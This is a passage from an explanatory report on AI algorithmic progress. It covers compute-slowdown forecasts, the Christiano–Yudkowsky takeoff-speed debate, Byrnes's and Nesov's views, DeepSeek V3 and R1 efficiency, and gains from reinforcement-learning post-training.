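where γ measures how strongly effective compute raises the time horizon. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

To check that γ is roughly constant, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was similar in both families, though it flattened a little for the largest models.

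The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, which imply a slowdown from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability, the delay grows from two years to seven.

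Much of the delay comes from the assumption that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues use a λ/β of about 0.95, so algorithms contribute almost half of the growth in the time horizon. If compute growth halved but algorithms kept improving at their old pace, growth in the time horizon would fall by about a quarter instead of half. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45%. AI systems that do research would change the result much more if they could replace experiment compute, but the forecast excludes that possibility by design.

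The dates already look too late. The forecast starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but Kokotajlo estimated in early 2026 that it was doubling every four months. Faster progress before the slowdown would also shorten the delays, because AI would pass more of the milestones before compute growth fell.

### Experiments that could settle it

The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose could directly measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the two are near-perfect complements, teams given twice the labour but the same compute would do hardly better than teams on normal budgets. If they are good substitutes, those teams would get much of the benefit of doubling both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost, which would also test the kind of labour most likely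 to become abundant.

Such a trial would need to vary the size of experiments as well as the total compute, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates diverge over experiment size. Some teams could be limited to models a thousandth the size of the company's largest, while others with the same total compute ran fewer, larger experiments. The company would then train a large model with each team's best recipe. If the recipes from small experiments did as well as the others, Davidson would be right that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. A fixed stock of chips would then support more useful experiments every time efficiency rose.

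A company could test for scale-dependent innovations by taking its training recipes from several past years and using each to train models at many sizes, from very small to near the frontier. If the newest recipe beats the oldest by the same factor at every size, the measured rate of progress doesn't depend on growing compute. If its lead keeps widening with size, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, part of that rate would disappear once training runs stopped growing.

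## Do gains come steadily or in rare large jumps?

A single invention, the Transformer, accounts for a large share of the progress that researchers have measured since 2017, through its growing lead over older designs. If efficiency depends on inventions of that size, the average rate of progress depends heavily on how many occurred in the period measured, and is a poor guide to any single year.

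Twenty 1.1x improvements multiply to 6.7x, the same total as one 6.7x improvement. Suppose a field gains 6.7x every two years on average, or about 2.6x a year. If the gains come from 1.1x improvements that arrive at random, ten a year on average, the field gains between 1.9x and 3.5x in about three years out of four. If they come from 6.7x improvements that arrive at random, one every two years on average, the field gains nothing in 61% of years, 6.7x in 30% and 45x or more in 9%. In the second case, a forecaster who watched the field for two years would have a 37% chance of seeing no progress.

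Measured progress can look smooth even when the discoveries behind it are uneven. If five companies adopt the same 6.7x improvement one after another, six months apart, their average efficiency rises about 1.5x each time. A chart of the average shows two years of steady growth from one discovery. When many teams each find small gains, their lucky and unlucky periods also tend to cancel out. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes a similar effect across technologies, in which each improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and the overlapping curves combine into a steady trend.

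Product releases have the opposite effect. A company that finds twenty improvements of 1.1x each, and releases a model only when all are ready, appears to have made one jump of 6.7x.

### The case for steady progress

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, the economist Robin Hanson argues from history that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small advances, with occasional exceptions such as nuclear weapons. He would change his mind if AI research produced two very large advances in a row, or if citations of recent machine-learning papers were unusually concentrated. Relative to the average for a paper's field and year, citations are distributed in nearly the same way across most fields, and Hanson expects the same of machine learning.

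The citation test is weaker than it looks. The citation distribution that fields share is very uneven, with a few papers receiving many times the average number of citations, so a match would show only that machine learning resembles other fields. Hanson concedes that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. Citation counts also leave out the many methods that companies keep secret.

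In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a powerful system before the system itself, because the worse version is easier to build. If a company could raise money for an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed it. Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Progress that is steady in this sense can still be extremely fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also gives a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

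Christiano's argument applies only to things that many people are trying hard to improve. In a 2021 debate with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra explained that Christiano would expect the cost of air travel per mile to change smoothly, but not the flight altitude record, which almost nobody was trying to raise. Algorithmic efficiency is more like the cost of air travel, since every large AI company saves money by improving it.

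Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that past ideas, including those in computer science, have been small enough for luck to average out across thousands or millions of contributors. He still expects wild acceleration once AI improves AI, but he thinks a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

### The case for sudden jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a technology's predecessor can contain 95% of its ideas and have almost none of its effect. In an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was a slightly slower aeroplane. He also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added little to existing techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance. His main example is humans and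 chimpanzees, which have similar brains but very different effects on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are.

Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the number of neutrons is multiplied by a constant factor each generation. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the number about 22,000-fold, while a factor of 1.001 increases it by about as much. The feedback from better algorithms to faster research has a similar threshold at a strength of 1, but growth would speed up before the feedback reached it. At the estimated current strength of 0.56, growth would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as without feedback, compared with 5 times at 0.8 and 10 times at 0.9. Forecasters would therefore get some warning, unless the feedback strengthened too fast for these effects to appear.

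Rob Bensinger, who also took part in the debate, doubted that the history of technologies such as steamships or bridges reveals much about whether a far more efficient algorithm exists, because that is a fact about the physical world. Cotra answered that such histories show how often someone finds a very large improvement when many people are looking for one. This evidence is useful for estimating how often large jumps occur, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular algorithm exists.

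Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree more about the end of the world than about measured efficiency. When Cotra suggested betting on how many benchmark trends would break upward within two or three years, Yudkowsky was wary, partly because he expects a trend that people can benchmark to continue, at least the next time. Both would start by extending the trend, but they disagree about how likely a break is.

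### Byrnes's catalogue of gains

Steven Byrnes approaches the question by listing the improvements themselves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sorts them into five groups.

| Source of gains | Examples | Byrnes's guess at the size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction | Mixture-of-experts, better optimisers | At most about 10x since 2018 |
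| Longer inputs | Designs that need less memory | Important, but no figure |
| Fitting the code to the hardware | Faster attention code, less precise numbers | Perhaps 3x to 20x on a given set-up, depending on the starting point |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning, reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

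The 10x gain is roughly the product of 3x from mixture-of-experts, 1.5x from five smaller changes combined and 2x from everything else. Over eight years, that is about 1.3x a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction brought larger gains, but a field can adopt each only once. Savings from using hardware more efficiently also run out, because a chip's utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit.

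Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a very different account in 2025, which Byrnes quotes. Amodei wrote that leading companies frequently find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. He guessed that progress was about 4x a year. One 10x gain equals nearly thirteen 1.2x gains multiplied together, so rare discoveries could account for most of the total, but Amodei didn't say exactly how often they happen.

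Byrnes considers this implausible, since 4x a year for seven years would come to 16,000x. The calculation is somewhat unfair, because Amodei gave 4x only as the current rate and cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68x. Byrnes answers that even three of the 10x gains would make 1,000x, and he suspects double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses might fall from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore the 60%, the company may record a 1.5x algorithmic gain. An outsider who has already counted the new chips at their usual efficiency would then count the same gain twice.

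Several readers of the essay raised objections:

- **Hardware use.** One reader noted that large training runs used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity from 2019 to 2025, with no large rise over time. Byrnes accepted this and revised his account. Engineers do a lot of work on new hardware just to keep efficiency where it was.
- **Missing innovations.** The same reader listed 15 methods that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested in their paper, including a version of the optimiser Muon, which the reader credited with about 2x. Byrnes raised his guess for the core algorithm from 3–5x to 10x. One of the paper's authors replied that it covered only innovations up to the middle of 2023.
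- **Hidden skill.** DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The reader saw this as evidence of algorithmic gains that no paper explains. Byrnes thinks that Gopher's data, which included 20 times as much text from books, could explain it equally well.
- **Post-training.** Another reader argued that reinforcement learning does count as efficiency, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. Byrnes replied that neither Epoch AI's estimate nor Amodei's covered such methods.

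The objection about post-training matters most for a forecast, because a catalogue that leaves reinforcement learning unmeasured can't show that progress since 2023 has been slow. The objection doesn't refute Byrnes's criticism of the older estimates. His figure for the core algorithm is also very uncertain, since readers' comments led him to double or triple it.

Readers also disagreed about whether distillation helps only once. One argued that after its invention, small models could improve only as fast as the large models they learn from. Byrnes agreed that they improve together, but pointed out that this keeps reducing the compute needed for a fixed ability. If a model distilled from an old model needs 100 billion parameters to reach some score, one distilled from a better model might need only 40 billion. He thinks this explains most of the yearly fall in inference compute. If so, a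 single invention can produce a steady trend for as long as the largest models keep improving.

### An undiscovered way of learning

Byrnes concludes that researchers soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow, until someone finds a fundamentally different approach. He attributes a stronger version of this view to Christiano, who thought in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and tools of 2017, could plausibly come close to matching the best systems in three years. Byrnes takes this view as a reason to expect a sudden jump, because other improvements will quickly follow if someone does find a different approach.

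In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that such an approach exists, since the human brain uses it. The brain's design fits into a fairly small genome, and brains have learned to farm, program computers and build rockets without any change to that design. He believes that language models lack this ability and always will. He guesses that an AI with a brain-like learning algorithm could reach human level on a single gaming chip, using a thousandth of the compute that developers spent on language models in 2022. Ordinary progress would take more than six years to deliver a 1,000x gain at 3x a year, or three years at 10x a year.

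His boldest estimate is that only 0 to 30 person-years of research, taking at most two calendar years, would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Language models gain useful abilities early because they start from human writing, but a brain-like system would have to learn almost everything for itself. Most of the hard work would therefore already be done by the time it could do anything that language models couldn't.

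The brain is good evidence that more efficient learning is possible, but it gives little reason to expect that efficiency to arrive all at once. Evolution built the brain in small steps, most of which must have been useful on their own, so partial versions of the algorithm may be useful too. A company with a large data centre could also run an inefficient version long before anyone could train one on a gaming chip. Efficiency might then improve very fast but visibly, over several years. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck took years to remove, and he can't think of one. Working out how to make an inefficient algorithm 1,000 times more efficient could be such a bottleneck.

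Byrnes responds to the common objection that someone would already have found a much better algorithm if one existed. He concedes that breakthroughs are rarely overlooked for long in profitable fields, but cites Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as exceptions. He also compares the undiscovered algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had found when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He expects language models to help the search for the algorithm no more than ordinary research software does.

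### A missing invention that could take decades

Vladimir Nesov also thinks today's methods lack an efficient way to learn, but he explores how long it might take to invent one. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) argues that AI could automate its own training between 2028 and 2032 and still learn slowly. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Such a system would think 100 to 1,000 times faster than a person, but to learn a deep new skill it would have to spend weeks or months training its next version. It would still lack efficient online learning, the ability to keep learning such skills while working.

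Nesov expects growth in compute to slow from about 2028, and more sharply after 2032. Slow-learning AI might then have little advantage over people in finding the missing invention. In his slow scenario, robots eventually build more robots and chips, doubling their industry every year. Ten doublings increase compute about 1,000-fold by 2044–2050, which shortens each round of training enough for AI to do centuries' worth of research.

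Nesov means this as a late limit. He thinks the invention could come at any time, and he gives a 50% chance of a takeoff by 2032. Asked why progress would stall for so long, he replied that Transformers had in some sense taken more than 60 years to invent. A reader objected that Transformers would have been useless before computers were fast enough to run them. The objection is strong because Nesov believes today's compute is already enough for the missing invention.

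Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gives a reason to expect a shorter wait. It lists as landmarks modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. At that pace, needing one more landmark would not place human-level AI far in the future. The list was made in hindsight, though, and nobody knows whether efficient online learning is as hard to find as the landmarks on it. Heavily funded researchers are looking for alternatives to today's methods, according to the Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

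### The record from 2023 to 2026

Hanson's view implied that no company would pull far ahead through one discovery. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so no company has done so, at least among released models. But rivals might have copied large discoveries quickly, so the short lag is better evidence about who benefits from discoveries than about how large they are. Hanson's timing looks much worse. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because he expected progress to come in small steps, but small steps can evidently come very quickly.

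Christiano would have predicted rising investment and fairly regular improvement on heavily contested benchmarks. Both happened, and forecasters came close on several benchmark scores for 2025. Reasoning models are the clearest candidate for a jump in these years, but they spread across the industry within months, and the world economy stayed on its usual trend. Christiano's own test, which concerns how quickly world output doubles, remains undecided.

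Yudkowsky won the one clear bet between them, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that he had lost. He had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proofs and there was no trend to extend.

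Byrnes's catalogue implied that the core algorithm improves slowly, at about 1.3x a year. The NanoGPT speedrun, which holds the data fixed, suggests a faster rate of 1.6x to 2x. Byrnes's larger claim, that language models will never reach superintelligence, is still open, but their rapid progress in 2026 makes it harder to defend. Nesov's argument hasn't been tested yet, because he expected current methods to keep advancing quickly until at least 2028.

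Extending the past trend already allows for some jumps, since the 3x estimate covers the years in which the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction arrived. Adding an allowance for jumps of that size would count them twice. An algorithm that cut training compute 1,000-fold within two years would have no precedent in the data, so forecasters have to estimate its probability separately, largely by judgement.

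## What did DeepSeek-V3 and R1 show about the pace of progress?

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that rivalled the best American ones. It put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Investors reacted as if DeepSeek had made a sudden leap in efficiency, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called this reaction baffling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The two models make a good test case because DeepSeek published much more about their training than OpenAI or Anthropic do about theirs.

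### How V3 saved compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer. In most of its layers, V3 replaces that block with 256 small "expert" networks, plus one that every token uses. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores.

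Routers tend to favour a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their chips idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

V3 also needs less memory to run. As a Transformer generates text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and in long texts this cache takes up a lot of memory. V3 compresses each token's entry into a much shorter list of numbers and expands it when needed, which requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, V3 uses as many operations to look back over earlier tokens as it does for everything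 else. For Llama 3 70B, that point comes at about 50,000 tokens.

During training, V3 predicts both the next token and the one after it. An extra module makes the second prediction from the main model's internal state and the next token, so the model learns more from each passage. DeepSeek can discard the module when training ends.

Most of V3's multiplications use 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. These cover a narrow range, so one very large value can ruin the precision of the values around it. DeepSeek therefore rescales the numbers in small groups and keeps the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

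Only DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design and multi-token prediction clearly count as algorithmic progress in training, because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability. The compressed key-value cache mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, and 8-bit arithmetic lowers the cost of each operation but not the number of operations.

### What the $5.6 million covers

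DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

DeepSeek says this leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries, and probably the training of an early R1-series model. V3 learned from that model's outputs in post-training, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training are far too few to have trained it as well. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. He guesses that this was a half to a third of what a major American AI company had.

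A standard formula gives V3's training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes about two operations per active parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. V3 has 37 billion active parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, FLOP.

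Meta's largest model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is 11.6 times as much as V3 took. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* gives 30.8 million chip-hours for the Llama model, also 11.6 times the figure for V3's pre-training. Each chip therefore did about as many operations an hour in both runs, and almost all of V3's saving in chip-hours came from doing fewer operations. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic where Meta used 16-bit, but it probably lost most of the benefit to moving data between experts on different chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's run used only 23% of the chips' capacity.

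### How R1 learned to reason

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes a first version, R1-Zero, which it trained from V3's pre-trained base without any human examples of reasoning. For each question in maths, coding or logic, the model writes 16 answers. A program then checks each answer against the known solution, or runs the code, and gives a reward for being right (and for using the required format). Each answer gets a score relative to its group:

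score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. A common older method trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict rewards. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for it.

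During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions and added 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then retrained the base model on all of them and finished with more reinforcement learning.

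DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Training R1 from V3's base model, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. That figure doesn't cover training V3 or the earlier experiments on a smaller model. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million.

R1 took about 5% more chip time to train than V3 and scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with V3's 39.2%. The gains were much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose from 42.0% to 49.2%, and on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where it rose from 24.9% to 30.1%. An estimate of R1's overall efficiency gain would therefore be very large if based on AIME but modest if based on SimpleQA. R1 also uses more compute for each answer, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

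OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, only one month after the version of o1 it compared R1 with. R1 scored slightly higher than that version on AIME but far lower on SimpleQA, where o1 scored 47.0%. Of the 11 benchmarks with scores for both models, o1 scored higher on six.

### A break in the trend or a point on it?

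The case for a break in the trend is that DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, outperformed it with 11.6x less compute. At that pace, efficiency would grow about 360x a year, but other comparisons give very different rates.

| Comparison | Saving | Months apart | Implied rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 and Llama 3.1 405B | 11.6x in compute | 5 | 360x |
| V3 and Llama 3 70B | about 2x in compute | 8 | 2.8x |
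| V3 and GPT-4 | about 6x in compute | 21 | 2.8x |
| V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, treated as equally good | about 5.4x in cost | 8.5 | 11x |
| V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowing for V3 being worse | about 2.7x in cost | 8.5 | 4x |
| R1 and o1 | about 10x in compute | 1 | 1 trillion x |

V3 was better than the model it is compared with in each of the first three rows, so the true rates would be somewhat higher. The compute figures for GPT-4 and o1 are outside estimates, and Epoch AI calls its own figure for o1 speculative. The Sonnet rows assume a training cost of $30 million, because Amodei gives only "a few $10M's".

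The 360x figure reflects Meta's caution more than five months of research. Meta chose a standard design in which every parameter is active, although mixture-of-experts models had existed for years, and credited most of its gains over Llama 2 to better data and larger scale. A reader of MIRI's 60x estimate for catch-up progress similarly objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

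Amodei argued that V3 fit the existing trend. His guess of 4x a year implied that a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have been 3x to 4x cheaper to train. He judged V3 about 2x worse than the American models on the same scale, so a model of its quality could cost 8x less without breaking the trend. V3's saving was smaller than that, so he called it "on-trend at best."

Amodei's calculation assumes about a year between the models, but his essay puts them 7 to 10 months apart. Over that period, progress of 4x a year gives a gain of 2.2x to 3.2x, or 4.5x to 6.3x with the allowance for quality. V3's saving of about 5.4x falls within the second range, so V3 looks on trend rather than behind it. This result depends heavily on the quality allowance, and without it the implied rate is 11x a year. The allowance is Amodei's guess about a competitor's model, made in an essay arguing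 for limits on chip exports to China. His 4x may also include cheaper hardware and better engineering, so the purely algorithmic rate may be lower.

Amodei's reading is still the more convincing of the two. Excluding comparisons with an unusually wasteful model or between models released only weeks apart, the estimates are roughly 3x to 11x a year, close to the range that other evidence supports. But the estimates from V3 vary so much that they do little to narrow that range.

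### How much help did DeepSeek have?

V3 and R1 could fit the trend and still be mostly catch-up progress. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. If so, V3 made public a level of efficiency that those companies had already reached privately, and outsiders mistook it for a new advance.

DeepSeek may also have learned from its rivals' models. It acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add any on purpose. Gibney (2025) reports in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that the company denied R1's success depended on rivals' outputs. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers.

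The timing supports DeepSeek's account of R1's reasoning, at least in part. V3's training data ended in July 2024, two months before the o1 preview, and OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but not its full reasoning. DeepSeek had also published its group-scoring method and its compressed cache before o1 appeared. However, o1's release did show that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched once someone had shown it was possible. Amodei adds that companies had spent so little on this kind of training that even $1 million bought large gains, which made o1 unusually easy to match.

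DeepSeek's distillation of its own model, R1, provides better evidence of what distillation can do. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's 800,000 examples. That model scored 72.6% on AIME, not far below R1, so copying a reasoning model was evidently much easier than building the first one.

Some people also took V3 as proof that a shortage of chips doesn't hold back research, but DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips, so V3 is weak evidence for this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among the innovations that took significant compute, the amount needed doubled each year.

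### What happened next

Chinese developers built larger models after V3, which suggests that V3 did not mark a lasting change in the pace of progress. If it had, they should have overtaken the leaders or needed less compute. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has about 2.4 trillion and uses 95 billion of them for each token, according to CFi.CN's report on DeepSeek V4's post-training (2026). Amodei had predicted that companies would spend any savings on more capable models.

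By April 2026, Epoch AI had found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had widened somewhat, while the gap in ability had stayed about the same. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may actually be growing. We would expect a steady lag if both sides kept improving at similar rates and the followers kept copying.

V4-Flash, the smaller model in DeepSeek's next generation, keeps V3's sparse design but uses 13 billion parameters for each token, about a third as many as V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Flash, in its most thorough reasoning mode, beat the previous best open model on coding and mathematics. It did much worse than V4 Pro on factual knowledge, which depends more on the total number of parameters.

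Prices still differ widely between models. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) cites a finding that V4-Flash cost less than a hundredth as much as Claude Fable 5 to run on benchmark tests. Wallstreetcn's report on the same figures (2026) lists V4-Flash at 3 cents a task and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, at 86 cents, so Chinese models are not all this cheap. The models also differ in ability.

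In September 2026, V4.1-Flash outperformed a month-old version of V4 Pro with about a third of the parameters and a quarter of the price per token, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). Much of the new work in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) further compresses the cache, which lowers the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that early outside tests pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability.

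Prices can also reflect profit margins. In 2025, R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, but Epoch AI attributed most of this 27-fold gap to OpenAI's higher margins. Treating the whole gap as algorithmic progress would therefore overstate that progress.

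## How long can reinforcement learning and post-training keep improving?

DeepSeek's R1 doubled V3's score on a mathematics competition with about 5% more chip time. If developers can keep finding gains like that, algorithmic progress will be faster than older estimates based on pre-training imply. But a company can start using reinforcement learning at scale only once. If that first step brought most of the benefit, the fast progress since 2024 is a poor basis for forecasting the next five years.

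Post-training is also the least measured part of algorithmic progress, because companies rarely publish how much compute it takes. The table shows most of what outsiders know.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | 100,000 chip-hours | 3.75% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 chip-hours, about 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% |
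| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not published | About 100%, judging by a company chart |

The first row comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI calculated the next two in May 2025. For Phi-4-reasoning, it multiplied 90 training steps by 64 problems per step, 8 attempts per problem and a guess of 10,000 tokens per attempt. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points to the Grok 4 chart. OpenAI has said only that o3 used 10x as much training compute as o1, which almost certainly refers to the reinforcement learning stage.

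The Nvidia and Microsoft models reason well despite their small budgets, but their developers first trained them on reasoning written by R1 and o3-mini. Their budgets are therefore weak evidence of what the next frontier advance will require.

### What reasoning was worth

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated for Epoch AI how much early reasoning models improved compute efficiency. They fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Other benchmarks and a pair of Claude models gave results from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute of the original models, so nearly all of the 10x counts as efficiency.

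Ho and Berg think many earlier post-training methods brought gains similar in size to those from reasoning, though often only on a narrow set of tasks. Reasoning helped more widely. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Scores for creative writing and for guessing where a photograph was taken barely changed.

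Part of the 10x comes from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally, so a total of 10x would be the product of roughly 3x from each. Extended thinking also made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, and users pay for that with every answer. A forecast of training efficiency alone would therefore use a figure nearer 3x. The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which is a guess.

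A later comparison suggests a larger total. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after pre-training, but scored 127 and 149 on capability, apparently on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues treat 6.5 points on that index as equivalent to 2.7x as much training compute, so the 22-point gap is equivalent to about 30x. Using the scores Epoch AI listed at the end of 2025, the gap is 17 or 18 points, or about 14x to 17x. These figures also include the benefit of longer thinking.

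### One jump or a faster trend?

A lasting change in the trend would matter far more than a single 10x gain, which adds only 1.6x a year to progress when spread over five years. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. By the same conversion, the extra 7 points equal 2.9x a year in effective compute, which would compound to more than 200x over five years.

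Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had really sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

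The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools, and developers have probably not trained models for this setup. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically.

The table lists the record scores on the index. The last column, which is not from Epoch AI, gives the average pace since the row above.

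| Record holder | Date | Score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132 | 5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 14 |

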